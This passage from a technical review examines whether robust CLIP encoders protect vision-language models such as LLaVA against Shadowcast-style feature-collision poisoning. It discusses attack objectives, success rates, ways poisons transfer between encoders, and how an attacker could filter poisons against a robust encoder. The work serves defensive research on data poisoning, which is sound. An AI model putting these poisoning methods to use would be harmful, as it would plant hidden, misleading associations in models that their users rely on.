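where δ is the perturbation and J is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. Consider a single number in the feature vector. A perturbation with random signs pushes it up through some pixels and down through others, and most of the effect cancels. If the attacker matches every sign to the derivative, all contributions add up. With N colour values of equal influence, the matched perturbation has about √N times the effect of a random one, or about 580 times for the 339,000 values of a LLaVA-1.5 image.

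Projected gradient descent against CLIP chooses the sign of each pixel change to match CLIP's derivatives. A robust encoder has different derivatives, so the signs match only partly and much of the effect should cancel. Some will remain, as it did when Shadowcast poisons transferred between VLMs. The linear approximation behind this argument becomes less reliable as the perturbation grows.

Schlarmann and colleagues found that images attacked through ordinary CLIP, with changes of at most 4/255, no longer ruined the captions of VLMs with robust encoders. This supports the reasoning above, but the limit was half of Shadowcast's, and the attacks targeted captions rather than another image's features. A robust encoder is therefore likely to weaken circulating poisons made for ordinary CLIP. This advantage may not last, because the robust encoders are also public and attackers could use them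 to make new poisons.

### Poisons made against the robust encoder itself

An attacker who optimizes against the robust encoder can try to move an image's features the full r(ε) toward the target. Croce and colleagues ran a very similar attack, although they studied image filtering and did not train any model on the results. They tested whether someone could disguise pornographic images as harmless ones in a system that classifies each image by its nearest neighbour in feature space.

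Their attack changes an image x within 8/255 so as to minimize

Σ over y in Y of ‖ F(x + δ)/‖F(x + δ)‖ − F(y)/‖F(y)‖ ‖²

where Y is a set of 16 images from the class the attacker wants to imitate. This is the collision objective with vectors scaled to length one and 16 targets in place of one. The attacker knows the encoder but not the 1,500 labelled images used for comparison, much as a poisoner may know a VLM's encoder but not its other training data. The robust encoder was a ConvNeXt-B version of CLIP that the researchers had trained with FARE at 4/255, so the attack had twice the training radius.

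| Share of images whose nearest neighbour is in the attacker's class | Ordinary CLIP | Robust CLIP (FARE) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe images, no attack | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Unsafe images, attacked to look safe | 89.0% | 18.6% |
| Safe images, no attack | 4.0% | 7.2% |
| Safe images, attacked to look unsafe | 89.2% | 34.2% |

The robust encoder stopped most of these attacks at Shadowcast's perturbation budget, well outside the range where FARE's loss gives a bound. It also classified unaltered images about as well as ordinary CLIP, so its stability didn't come from merging the classes. Of the measurements here, this is the strongest support for using a robust encoder against collisions.

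It is less clear how the rates would translate to poisoning. An image can have its nearest neighbour in the attacker's class and still be some distance from that neighbour, so the table probably overstates the number of true collisions. It could also understate them, because Croce and colleagues ran 200 optimization steps while Xu and colleagues ran 2,000. But more steps barely strengthened the attack in a related test by Croce and colleagues, so the difference may not matter much.

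An attacker with a copy of the encoder could also test each poison before releasing it and discard the failures. If 18.6% to 34.2% of 200 poisons got close enough to their targets, the attacker would have 37 to 68 usable ones, and Shadowcast needed only 30 to 50. The robust encoder would then make the attack more work without preventing it. These success rates come from a different task, but the calculation shows why a defender needs to know what share of poisons get through as well as how far the poisons' features move on average.

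Croce and colleagues tested LLaVA's own encoder, ViT-L/14, with a smaller perturbation budget of 4/255. They took sets of three images in which people had judged which of two candidates looked more like a reference image, then perturbed the reference to try to reverse the encoder's choice. Ordinary CLIP agreed with people in 81.7% of cases without an attack and in none under attack. Under attack, the FARE version agreed in 65.4% of cases and the TeCoA version in 74.9%. The test compares distances within the same feature space, so a change of scale alone can't produce a good score. By this measure TeCoA's features are more stable than FARE's, which the distances from the original CLIP could not show.

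The protection should also vary with the subjects, because D does. Schlarmann and colleagues trained ViT-L/14 with FARE at a radius of 4/255 and attacked it within the same radius. Accuracy fell from 96.0% to 74.4% on STL-10, which has ten broad categories such as cats and ships. It fell from 63.8% to 12.7% on a set of car models, and from 22.0% to 2.6% on aircraft types. The car and aircraft sets are harder anyway because they have many more classes, but the pattern is what the bound predicts when features of different classes lie close together. Two dashboard warning lights may be more like the car models in this respect than like cats and ships.

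An attacker can reduce D further by choosing the pairs instead of matching them at random, as Shadowcast does. With 200 photos of each subject, there are 40,000 possible pairs, and an attacker with the encoder can compute all their distances from 400 feature vectors. A defender who measures D on random pairs would therefore overestimate the distance a careful attacker has to cover.

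## Does the perturbation have to become visible?

The displacement bound limits what an attacker can do within a small perturbation budget. An attacker who uses a larger budget may still reach a collision. Defenders then hope that the target will be visible enough in the image to reveal the poisoning, but the bound doesn't imply that it will be.

To see why, suppose an artificial encoder F(x) outputs only the average brightness of an image, on a scale from 0 to 255, and that a photo of Biden averages 100 and a photo of Trump 140. Changing every colour value by at most 8 steps moves the average by at most 8, so a poison within Shadowcast's budget of 8/255 stays at least 32 short of a collision. With a budget of 40 steps, the attacker can succeed by brightening the whole photo, provided few values are already close to white. The result is a pale picture of Biden with nothing of Trump in it.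 The encoder resists small changes, but a collision doesn't make the target visible.

Real encoders have to distinguish people, animals and road signs, so their features depend on much more than brightness. We need experiments to find out whether matching a target's features in a robust encoder makes the target visible in the poisoned image.

### Matching features in a robust classifier

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, optimized what amounts to the collision objective on a robust network. They trained two ResNet-50 image classifiers on photos of nine broad animal classes, one in the ordinary way and one adversarially. They then altered a source photo to bring its features, taken from the last layer before classification, as close as possible to those of a target photo.

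The size of a change was measured by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of all squared changes, with colour values running from 0 to 1. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so changing each one by 2/255 gives a length of √150,528 × 2/255, or about 3.0, which was also the network's training radius. The main test allowed changes up to 1,000 long, which was effectively no limit, since the distance from an all-black image to an all-white one is 388.

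With the ordinary network, the altered photo usually still looked like the source, although its features nearly matched the target's, whereas the robust network gave it the broad look of the target. The robust network had the same effect when the search began from random noise, and when the target belonged to a class the network had never trained on.

A poisoner has to stay close to the source photo, and Engstrom and colleagues also tested this case by capping the size of the change. In the ordinary network, the altered photo's features came close to the target's under a tight cap. In the robust network, they did not until the cap was far larger than the training radius. Even under small caps, where the robust network's features matched poorly, recognisable parts of the target appeared in the photo.

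This is good evidence for the claim, but it consists of example images that the researchers judged themselves. Their explanation is that adversarial training makes a network insensitive to changes that people don't notice either, which pushes it towards the features people use. This is incomplete, because the brightness encoder is also insensitive to small changes. The network also had to tell nine kinds of animal apart, and robustness limited which features it could use for that.

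### The same effect in robust CLIP

Croce and colleagues found similar behaviour in a version of CLIP they had fine-tuned with FARE. Starting from a noisy grey image, they adjusted the pixels until the features pointed in nearly the same direction as those of a chosen photo. This gave meaningless noise with ordinary CLIP, but with the robust version it gave a picture with the photo's subject, colours and layout, sometimes down to small lettering, even though the features consist of only 640 numbers. Different random starts gave pictures that differed mainly in small shifts or mirroring.

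They also optimised the pixels to match a text instead of a photo. With the robust encoder, the resulting images showed recognisable public figures and famous paintings, so a poison that has to imitate a politician might visibly resemble that politician.

These searches started from a grey image and could change it without limit. Many images may share nearly the same features, and the search returns whichever one it happens to reach. Croce and colleagues therefore showed that the optimizer can easily find an image that looks like the target. A poisoner starts from a photo of something else and wants the least conspicuous solution, which may not look like the target.

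The gradient gives some idea of what the first steps away from a real photo look like. Ganz and Elad (2023), in *CLIPAG*, adversarially fine-tuned a small version of CLIP on image-caption pairs, with a training radius of 1.5 in Euclidean length, or about 1/255 per colour value. They then computed which pixel changes would make a photo more similar to a given text. For ordinary CLIP, these changes formed a meaningless pattern with a visible grid of patches. For the robust version, they formed shapes related to the text, a property researchers call perceptually aligned gradients.

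Ganz and Elad also report results, though for image generation. CLIPDraw adjusts a set of curves until CLIP scores the drawing as similar to a prompt. It normally has CLIP score many randomly altered copies of the drawing, because otherwise the curves tend to score well without depicting anything. Ganz and Elad left out the altered copies, then used a separate, larger CLIP model to pick the right prompt for each drawing out of 100. It picked correctly for 1% of the drawings made with ordinary CLIP and 32% of those made with the robust version.

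So about two thirds of the robust encoder's drawings still failed to convey their subject to the judge. *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) similarly criticizes CLIPAG's pictures as often unrealistic and heavily dependent on the altered copies, which suggests that the gradients alone carry too little information. This weakness is a problem for generating pictures, but it may help a poisoner, who only needs the features to match. Where the gradient doesn't resemble the target, the perturbation may come out as odd texture.

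Projected gradient descent with a per-value limit probably makes the resemblance even harder to see. It uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so each step changes a pixel with a weak gradient as much as one on a strong outline.

### What people report seeing

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed perturbed images to 119 participants recruited online. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the participant then chose which of nine animal categories described it best. The researchers corrected the answers for random clicking, which they estimated from trials with simple shapes.

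The researchers made the perturbations with four versions of ResNet-50, one trained ordinarily and three trained adversarially against perturbations of Euclidean length up to 1, 3 and 10. Some perturbations pushed an image away from its category and others pushed it towards a chosen one. The main results are for perturbations of length 30, which the researchers estimate is about the largest length at which random noise doesn't affect people's answers.

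Perturbations from the ordinary network barely affected people's answers. With those from the radius-3 network, about 90% of answers no longer named the original category. When the attack aimed at a particular category, 60% of answers named it, compared with 11% expected by chance. As a control, mixing in part of a real photo from the target category, up to the same perturbation length, had no effect. The robust network's perturbations therefore change the apparent subject much more efficiently than a simple overlay does.

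One variant of Gaziv and colleagues' experiment comes close to feature collision. They averaged the features of 60 photos from each of nine new animal categories, then moved other images' features towards these averages. People's answers still shifted to the intended categories, though less often on average than in the main test. None of the studies discussed here showed people collision poisons crafted against a robust CLIP encoder, so this variant is the nearest substitute.

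To compare these changes with Shadowcast's, it helps to convert them to a common scale, for images of 224 by 224 pixels:

| Change | Euclidean length | Same length spread evenly over all values |
|---|---|---|
| Training radius of Ganz and Elad's CLIP | 1.5 | 1/255 |
| Training radius of Engstrom and colleagues' network | 3.0 | 2/255 |
| Shadowcast's budget, fully used | 12.2 | 8/255 |
| Main test by Gaziv and colleagues | 30 | 20/255 |
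| Typical distance between two ImageNet photos | 130 | 85/255 |

The 60% and 90% therefore come from changes about two and a half times as long as Shadowcast's. This conversion slightly overstates what Shadowcast's budget allows, because a limit on length lets an attacker concentrate the change where it most affects the picture (a length of 30 is enough to turn 900 values from black to white), while Shadowcast's limit holds every value to 8 steps. Gaziv and colleagues report that, with their most effective network, the intended category passes 10% of answers at a length of about 9, so most viewers would probably still name the original subject at Shadowcast's budget.

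### A gap between the model and the viewer

A defender wants any perturbation that moves the encoder's features to the target to be large enough for people to notice the target too. In Gaziv and colleagues' experiments, people needed roughly twice as large a perturbation as a robust network did to change their category choices at the same rate. This network was trained separately from the robust network used to make the images. At perturbation sizes between those two levels, the network assigns a new category while most people still see the old one.

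A poisoner would want to work in that interval. It may be narrower for feature collision than for classification, because an image can cross into another category well before its features match those of a particular photo. If a full collision takes twice the perturbation of a category change, the interval disappears. These experiments aren't enough to determine that ratio, which probably varies with the pair of subjects.

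They also found that networks trained against a limit on each colour value, as FARE and TeCoA are, had a significantly weaker effect on people in the targeted test than networks trained against a limit on the perturbation's length. The 60% is therefore likely to be optimistic for the robust encoders a VLM developer would install. However, Ganz and Elad found that training their CLIP with a limit of 2/255 per value gave generated pictures of a similar character, so the alignment doesn't vanish, but they compared the pictures by eye.

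The attacker may not need a larger budget. In Croce and colleagues' image-filtering test, some attacks on the robust encoder succeeded within 8/255, but the success rates don't measure whether a viewer would see the attacker's class in the images.

It is also unclear how visible a change of 8/255 is. Schlarmann and colleagues call changes of 2/255 "completely imperceptible" and say that a user could notice 4/255 when paying close attention. This is their own judgement, and they describe no test with viewers. If they are right, an attentive reviewer could already notice Shadowcast's poisons, whichever encoder the developer uses. But the reviewer would notice some graininess, which is easy to attribute to compression or a cheap camera. A robust encoder would improve on this only if it turned the graininess into something that looks wrong.

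### Visible changes that look innocent

A reviewer can reject a poison because the image looks tampered with or because the text no longer fits it. Gaziv and colleagues tested neither judgment directly. They asked people what an image showed, not whether someone had altered it. Many of the images that changed people's answers may have looked like ordinary photos, and the researchers warn that malicious actors could use such methods to disrupt perception subtly.

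A perturbation that completely changes a photo's apparent subject would still help the defender against feature-collision poisoning. Reviewers who see Trump in a photo paired with text about Biden will reject the pair as mislabelled, however natural the photo looks.

Partial changes are harder to catch. Engstrom and colleagues took photos and raised a single entry in the robust network's feature vector, such as one that responds to stripes or to red limbs. They stopped as soon as it exceeded all the others, so that the original content survived. The photos gained stripes or red limbs that blended into the scene. Anyone comparing the two versions would see the difference, but someone who saw only the altered one might notice nothing odd, and a caption naming the animal would still be correct.

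How much this helps a poisoner depends on the text. If the text names a politician, a reviewer can easily check the name against the face. In Shadowcast's persuasion tasks, however, the text expresses an opinion, such as that a meal is nutritious. If a photo of a healthy meal is altered to look somewhat like fried food, a reviewer may disagree with the text without thinking that it belongs to another picture.

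### Robust CLIP as a measure of visible change

Asking people to judge how visible every poison is takes time, so a researcher might want to measure visibility automatically. Croce and colleagues studied whether distances between robust CLIP features can predict how similar people find two images. Their main test used the same kind of three-image comparisons as their attack on LLaVA's encoder.

Robust training improved the encoders' agreement with people on unaltered images, which is unusual because such training normally reduces accuracy. For LLaVA's encoder, ViT-L/14, agreement rose from 81.7% to 87.2% with FARE and 89.1% with TeCoA. For ConvNeXt-B, another CLIP encoder, it rose from 87.2% to 90.6% with FARE and 92.3% with TeCoA. Croce and colleagues suggest that adversarial training suppresses features that are meaningless to people, so the encoder relies more on meaningful ones.

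However, the images in this test differ in things like pose, colour and the number of objects, so nobody had to detect a faint perturbation. A second set of judgements is more relevant because it covers small image patches with distortions that a poison might resemble. On these, the FARE version of ConvNeXt-B agreed with people in 74.0% of cases, compared with 68.2% for ordinary CLIP. Under attack within 4/255, the FARE model's agreement fell to 19.0%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

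Measuring visibility with the encoder under attack creates a deeper problem. A successful collision by definition moves the poison's features far from the base image's, so the measured change will be large whether or not people can see it. The brightness encoder from the beginning would give the pale photo of Biden the same features as a photo of Trump.

An experimenter would do better with a measure that the attacker hasn't optimized against. One candidate is DreamSim, a combination of three ordinary encoders tuned on human judgements. It agreed with people in 96.2% of cases in the main test. An attack aimed at DreamSim reduced agreement to 0.5%, but poisons crafted against a different, robust encoder should affect it less. Any such measure needs the base image for comparison, which the experimenter has but a developer screening submitted data usually doesn't.

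### Someone has to look

Even an obvious trace of the target protects a model only if a person or an automatic filter inspects the image. A person who spent five seconds on each image would need about five hours to check the 3,500 clean images in Shadowcast's experiments, and about 220 hours to check the 158,000 examples in LLaVA's original instruction tuning if each had its own image.

Spot checks take less work, and a single discovery may be enough to make a developer examine the rest. With 50 poisons among 3,550 images, a random sample of 100 contains at least one poison about three times in four. If the same 50 were spread among 158,000 examples, the chance would be about 3%, although the poisons might also do less damage when so diluted. Both figures assume that the reviewer recognises a poison on seeing it. The experiments with robust networks make that plausible for large changes but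 leave it open at 8/255.

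## Does robustness to inference-time attacks block training-time poisons?

Researchers developed TeCoA, FARE and similar encoders to protect trained models from altered inputs. A poisoner alters the training data instead, so a defense against one attack may not work against the other. But the two attacks have much in common when the encoder is frozen. Experiments on small image classifiers show that adversarial training can stop most feature collisions, although it greatly reduces accuracy.

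### What changes when the attack comes before training

In an inference-time attack, the attacker searches for a perturbation after the developer has finalized the model's weights. An attacker with a copy of the model can immediately check whether the model gets the altered image wrong.

A poisoner has to move before the developer does. The final weights don't exist yet, and the attack succeeds only if the finished model gives a wrong answer about an image that nobody has altered. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, write the poisoner's problem as

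min over p of L(t, y′, θ(p)), where θ(p) are the weights that minimise the training loss on data containing p

The symbol p stands for the poisons, t for the target image and y′ for the label the attacker wants t to receive. Every change to the poisons changes the weights that training produces, so an exact solution would require retraining the model at every step of the search. Attackers use approximations instead. The MetaPoison attack, for instance, simulates a few training steps each time it adjusts the poisons.

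Feature collision needs no such simulation. If the encoder stays frozen, the attacker knows in advance what features each poison will have during training, and only has to assume that the rest of the model will learn to treat similar features alike. Crafting a poison then means attacking an already trained network, the encoder, and robust encoders are trained to resist this kind of attack.

An inference-time attack succeeds or fails on a single image, but during training a VLM's connector and language model learn from all the poisons together, including those whose features move only part of the way towards the target's. A developer therefore can't infer from an encoder's robust accuracy what share of poisoning attacks it will stop.

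Some perturbations work as both inference-time attacks and training-time poisons. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) used an existing face recognition model to create ordinary inference-time perturbations with ε = 8/255, then trained a model on the perturbed photos. Accuracy on the people in those photos fell to 8%.

Fu and Zhang list TeCoA and FARE as "training-time defenses", but the term refers to when the developer applies them, not when the attack happens.

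### Collisions against an adversarially trained classifier

Geiping and colleagues tested several defenses against feature collision on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photos in ten classes. They trained a ResNet-18 classifier, froze everything except its last layer, and retrained that layer from scratch on poisoned data. LLaVA similarly has a trainable part behind a frozen encoder.

The poisons were 500 images, 1% of the training data, each altered within a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice Shadowcast's. The researchers made them with Bullseye Polytope, an attack by Aghakhani and colleagues that surrounds the target with poisons in feature space. Each result comes from 20 trials, and every trial used a randomly chosen target image, wrong label and set of images to alter. A trial counted as a success only if the model gave the target the attacker's label.

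| Defense | Poison success (standard error) | Clean accuracy | Time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% (±5.59) | 91.97% | 8 |
| Random noise | 90% (±6.71) | 90.45% | 9 |
| Deep K-NN (filter) | 75% (±9.68) | 91.94% | 209 |
| Activation clustering (filter) | 0% (±5.59) | 91.34% | 7 |
| Spectral signatures (filter) | 0% (±5.59) | 92.09% | 9 |
| Differentially private training, noise 0.0001 | 100% (±5.59) | 92.72% | 8 |
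| Differentially private training, noise 0.001 | 100% (±5.59) | 91.26% | 8 |
| Differentially private training, noise 0.01 | 85% (±7.98) | 69.78% | 8 |
| Adversarial training, radius 8/255 | 5% (±4.87) | 77.80% | 42 |
| Adversarial training, radius 16/255 | 5% (±4.87) | 58.98% | 43 |
| Simulated poisons, 25% of each batch | 90% (±6.71) | 91.24% | 31 |
| Simulated poisons, 50% of each batch | 70% (±10.25) | 89.83% | 35 |
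| Simulated poisons, 75% of each batch | 10% (±6.71) | 88.64% | 40 |

Adversarial training with a radius of 8/255, half the poisons' budget, reduced the attack's successes from 20 in 20 trials to one. Doubling the radius to 16/255 brought no measurable gain and lowered clean accuracy by another 19 percentage points. The result at 8/255 is encouraging for robust CLIP, because FARE trained at 4/255 also uses half of Shadowcast's 8/255 budget.

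Adding random noise to the training images barely helped, although the noise moved every colour value by the full 16 steps. The benefit of adversarial training must therefore come from searching for harmful perturbations. Differentially private training limits the influence of each example by clipping the weight updates and adding noise to them. It didn't help much either, perhaps because 500 poisons with the same aim have a large combined influence.

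With only 20 trials, the success rates are very uncertain. A rate of 5% is one success, with a 95% confidence interval that extends to about 25%. The standard error of ±5.59 is a worst-case estimate that Geiping and colleagues give when all trials end the same way. Even zero successes in 20 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 17%. Adversarial training and the best version with simulated poisons differ by a single trial, which is too little to rank them on security. The 11-point difference in clean accuracy is much more informative.

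### Training against simulated poisons

Geiping and colleagues' own method, poison immunity, keeps the structure of adversarial training but replaces the simulated attack. For every training batch, the program takes these steps:

1. It splits the images at random into would-be poisons and would-be targets. In the version with 10% poison success, each image had a 75% chance of becoming a poison.
2. It picks a wrong label for the targets.
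3. It runs a few steps of a known poisoning attack, using the model's current weights, to alter the would-be poisons so that they would push the targets towards the wrong label.
4. It trains the model on the altered images and the targets, all with their original labels.

The developer doesn't know which image an attacker will target, so the program uses new random targets in every batch. The attack can also be short, because the program can compute it for the exact model it is training, while an attacker usually has to use a substitute model.

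This probably reduces accuracy less than ordinary adversarial training does, because the model only has to resist perturbations that help an attacker change its prediction for another image.

Geiping and colleagues also simulated gradient matching, an attack that alters poisons so that training on them changes the weights in nearly the same way as training on the target with the wrong label would. With this simulation, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in none of the 20 trials, and clean accuracy was 90.34%. The success rate of *Poison Frogs*, the original collision attack, fell from 100% to 0%, compared with 15% when the simulation used *Poison Frogs* itself. The protection therefore extends to attacks the model has not trained against.

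A similar method might work for CLIP. Instead of using FARE's attack, a developer could simulate collisions by moving each image's features towards those of another image in the batch and training the encoder to restore the original features. It is unclear whether this would preserve more clean accuracy than FARE, but the results on CIFAR-10 make it worth trying.

### An ordinary last layer on a hardened network

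A developer who swaps a robust encoder into LLaVA and then fine-tunes in the usual way makes only the frozen part of the model robust. Most of Geiping and colleagues' tests differ from this case because they kept their defense active while training the last layer. Their results for poison immunity therefore combine the effects of stable features and more careful training afterwards.

To test the base network's contribution separately, the researchers hardened it with simulated poisons, froze it, and then retrained the last layer normally on poisoned data. Clean accuracy was 88.66%, and the attack succeeded in 20% of trials (±8.94), compared with 10% when the defense was active throughout. Most of the protection therefore came from the frozen network, which is the part a robust encoder would replace. The gap between 10% and 20% is only two trials, so it is unclear whether hardening the last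 layer helped at all.

This is the paper's closest experiment to swapping the encoder, but the base network had trained against simulated poisons. The equivalent test for FARE or TeCoA would use a base network trained only against inference-time attacks, followed by an ordinary last layer. Geiping and colleagues don't report that combination. Adversarial training did about as well as simulated poisons in the main comparison, and most of the benefit of simulated poisons remained after ordinary retraining, so a good part of adversarial training's benefit probably would too.

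### Where the poisons ended up

To see how the defense worked, Geiping and colleagues plotted the images' features. One axis ran through the centres of the target's class and the poisons' class, and the second was perpendicular to it. The height of each point showed how strongly the model assigned the image to the poisons' class.

In the undefended model, the poisons clustered around the target in feature space. The model classified them according to their training label and gave the target the same label. In the defended model, the poisons no longer clustered around the target, as one would expect if that model's features were harder to move. A few still came close, but the model assigned them to the target's class despite their training label, in effect treating them as mislabelled images.

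The plots for the hardened network with an ordinary last layer also show no cluster around the target. A robust encoder would probably have the same effect in a VLM, because the effect depends only on the features.

It is less certain that a VLM would treat the remaining poisons as mislabelled. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 clean training images in the target's class, which can outweigh a few nearby poisons. The clean images in Shadowcast's experiments probably include few photos of Trump, if any, so what the model learned about him in earlier training would have to outweigh the poisons instead.

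### What the attacker knew

A defense can look strong because the attacker didn't know about it. When the developer retrains only the last layer, Geiping and colleagues generally give the attacker an exact copy of the frozen network, including any hardening. They found that the best way to attack poison immunity was to craft the poisons on a model hardened with the same method and settings. Also running the simulated attack during crafting weakened the poisons because it made the search too difficult.

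The paper doesn't specify what the attacker knows about each defense in the table, which matters most for adversarial training. Geiping and colleagues mention that a poisoner can overcome adversarial training at small radii by adding adversarial noise while crafting the poisons, which they say helps only if the training radius is smaller than the poisons' budget. The test with radius 8/255 meets that condition, but they don't say whether the attacker used this technique. The 5% could therefore overstate how well the defense works. The technique is designed for a model that keeps adding such noise during training, so it may help less against a frozen robust encoder followed by ordinary fine-tuning.

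For differentially private training, an attacker can add noise to the simulated weight updates, but this mainly helps gradient matching. The filters had favourable conditions. The researchers gave Deep K-NN and spectral signatures the number of poisons in the data, which a developer wouldn't know, and they describe the setting as ideal for filters because hundreds of poisons around one target are easy to find. They report no attempt by the attacker to evade the filters in this comparison.

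### Poisons meant to ruin accuracy

Many studies of adversarial training as a defense against poisons consider an attacker with a different goal, which is to make the model do badly on everything by perturbing a large part of the training data. Researchers call these attacks availability poisons or delusive attacks. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) proved that adversarial training limits the damage they do.

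Their theorem covers every data distribution an attacker can reach by moving each example by at most ε, which they describe as an ∞-Wasserstein ball. It says that training to minimise the adversarial loss on the perturbed data also minimises an upper bound on the ordinary loss on the original data. For a finite set of images with unchanged labels, the reason is simple. Let xᵢ be an original image, xᵢ′ its poisoned version and yᵢ its label. Then

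average of L(xᵢ, yᵢ) ≤ average of [ max of L(z, yᵢ) over all z with ‖z − xᵢ′‖∞ ≤ ε ]

If the attacker moved xᵢ by at most ε to get xᵢ′, then xᵢ lies within ε of xᵢ′. The maximum on the right-hand side is over all images z within that distance, including xᵢ, so the loss on xᵢ can't be larger than that maximum. A developer who makes the right-hand side small also makes the model accurate on the original images without seeing them.

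The theorem doesn't rule out a targeted collision. It implies that a model trained adversarially on the Biden photo that an attacker has given Trump-like features should also call the original photo "Joe Biden". This doesn't interfere with Shadowcast, which is meant to change the answer about a photo of Trump. That photo differs from every poison by far more than ε, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

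Average accuracy also hides targeted damage. If a model misclassifies one more of 10,000 test images, its accuracy falls by 0.01 percentage points. Even an attack on every photo of one politician may barely affect the average.

Tao and colleagues' theorem also requires the developer to minimise the whole model's adversarial loss on the poisoned data. Wang and colleagues' Δ²LLaVA does something similar by perturbing images throughout instruction tuning. The theorem offers no guarantee to a developer who freezes a FARE encoder and fine-tunes the language model in the usual way, because that minimises a different loss.

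Geiping and colleagues explain that if the attacker's goal changes from mislabelling one target to increasing the loss on all the data, the poisoning problem takes the same form as ordinary adversarial training. This makes adversarial training a natural defense against availability poisons. The theorem does not cover collisions, so the defense's success against them in the CIFAR-10 tests must have another cause, most likely the stability of the features.

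Tao and colleagues also found that adversarial training largely recovers the accuracy lost to delusive attacks. They attribute this to the model relying less on non-robust features, the faint patterns that help a classifier but change easily under small perturbations. Relying less on these features should also make feature collisions harder, so this part of their work supports the case for robust encoders more than the theorem does.

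### When the encoder itself learns from poisoned images

A frozen robust encoder does not change during fine-tuning, so poisoned fine-tuning data cannot alter its features. But if developers first train the encoder on images from the web, as Wang and colleagues did with ΔCLIP, an attacker may be able to poison those images.

*Exploiting Supervised Poison Vulnerability to Strengthen Self-Supervised Defense* (Styborski, Lyu et al., 2024) tested seven availability poisons on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100 and found that self-supervised encoders trained on poisoned images often did much worse than they would have on clean data. These encoders learn without labels, for example by giving similar features to two differently cropped or recoloured versions of the same photo. Other researchers had regarded this as a strong defense because availability poisons work by linking a hidden pattern to a class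 label. On the larger images of ImageNet-100, the encoders learned the poison patterns along with the real content.

VESPR adversarially trains one encoder on a classification task and a self-supervised task at the same time. It chooses perturbations that increase the classification loss, because classifiers learn the poison patterns especially quickly. These perturbations tend to disrupt the patterns, which forces the encoder to use the image's real content. Compared with six earlier defenses, VESPR raised the lowest ImageNet-100 accuracy across the poisons by 16% and the average by 9%.

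This is further evidence that adversarial perturbations can steer an encoder away from hidden patterns. But the test measures accuracy on clean images, which the poisons aim to lower for all classes. An encoder could do very well on it and still allow a collision between two particular photos. Styborski and colleagues also note that several availability poisons still reduce accuracy substantially under ordinary adversarial training, and some were designed to withstand it.

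In an additional experiment, they trained an ordinary classifier on inference-time perturbations used as poisons. Its features for a clean image and the poisoned version quickly grew apart during training, as the network learned to react more strongly to the perturbation. Accuracy on poisoned images approached 100%, while accuracy on clean images never improved. Keeping a trusted robust encoder frozen during fine-tuning prevents this, whereas unfreezing it may gradually remove the robustness. With ordinary CLIP, however, freezing the encoder makes collisions easier.

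### The advantage of moving last

A poisoner can't revise an image after the developer has downloaded it. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong et al., 2021) examines this problem for people who poison photos of themselves to protect their privacy. Tools such as LowKey and Fawkes, which had more than 500,000 downloads, perturb a photo before its owner posts it. A face recognition model trained on such photos should then fail to recognise the person in new, unaltered ones.

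Here the person altering the photos has a legitimate purpose, but the technical situation is similar to Shadowcast's, in that the perturbation has to work on every model that anyone later trains on the photo. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues show that it doesn't, because a company can train a model specifically to handle cloaked photos or wait for better face recognition methods that the cloak doesn't fool. They conclude that there is no real arms race, because the photos already collected stay the same while the models improve.

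A VLM developer can benefit from the same order of events, because an attacker can't adapt poisons already in a dataset to an encoder that appears later. The developer could even fine-tune a new FARE encoder after collecting the data, which takes little computation, and keep its weights private. The attacker would then have to craft poisons on some other robust encoder and hope they transfer.

Poisons may transfer quite well, however, between two encoders made from the same CLIP weights with the same method. Shadowcast's poisons worked to some extent across ordinary encoders, and these two could be much more alike than those were. The face recognition company also has an advantage over the VLM developer, because it knows that someone has cloaked the photos. The cloaking tools are public, and the company's model stops recognising people. Geiping and colleagues observe that developers can measure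 a general loss of accuracy and adjust their training, whereas a targeted attack gives no such signal. A VLM developer would therefore have to install the robust encoder as a precaution.

### The missing experiment on vision-language models

A limited search of preprints found no experiment that trains a VLM on Shadowcast-type poisons with TeCoA, FARE or a similar encoder, though one may exist. Xu and colleagues left adversarial training to future work and cited Geiping and colleagues' method as the example to adapt.

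*Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines the approaches of TeCoA and FARE in an encoder, CARE. It tests CARE by swapping it into the already trained LLaVA-1.5 and evaluating the model's captions and answers to questions about images. Like other tests that swap the encoder after training, these can't show what a language model would learn from poisoned data.

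*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares a data filter with ten other defenses on a range of attacks that includes Shadowcast. One of those defenses, RobustIT, changes how the model trains. It is probably the method from *Robust Anti-Backdoor Instruction Tuning in LVLMs* (2025), which regularizes the small adapters that developers train in place of the full model. On MP-Nav, another attack on VLM fine-tuning, RobustIT lowered the attack's success rate by 94.33 percentage points, but it also lowered clean performance by 36.83 points. A change to training can therefore stop a VLM poison, though clean performance fell even more here than it did under adversarial training with the larger radius on CIFAR-10. We can't infer from this result how well a robust encoder would do.

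The most informative VLM experiment comes from *DP^2-VL*, a paper on privacy. Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on photos of private individuals paired with texts that named them. Before training, they perturbed some of the photos by at most 8/255 to move their features away from the original features and towards the opposite direction. They then asked the model about new, unaltered photos of the same people. The figures below are for simple prompts, such as a request to describe the image.

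| Share of training photos perturbed | Model identifies the person |
|---|---|
| 0% | 94.00% |
| 20% | 84.62% |
| 40% | 83.59% |
| 60% | 58.57% |
| 80% | 50.69% |
| 100% | 2.14% |

When all the photos were perturbed, the model almost never learned to recognise the person, even though people would see the same face in every picture. This confirms that a VLM learns from an image's features and that a change of 8/255 is enough to control what it learns. Miao and colleagues tried to undo the perturbations with image processing but did not test a robust encoder.

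In the intermediate rows, the model still identified the person about half the time when only a fifth of the photos kept their original features. Since a successful collision poison acts like an unaltered photo with the wrong name, a robust encoder that stopped 80% of collisions might still let through enough to teach the model the wrong name. The comparison is rough, because the unaltered photos carried the correct name and no other training data contradicted it.

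### What carries over from CIFAR-10

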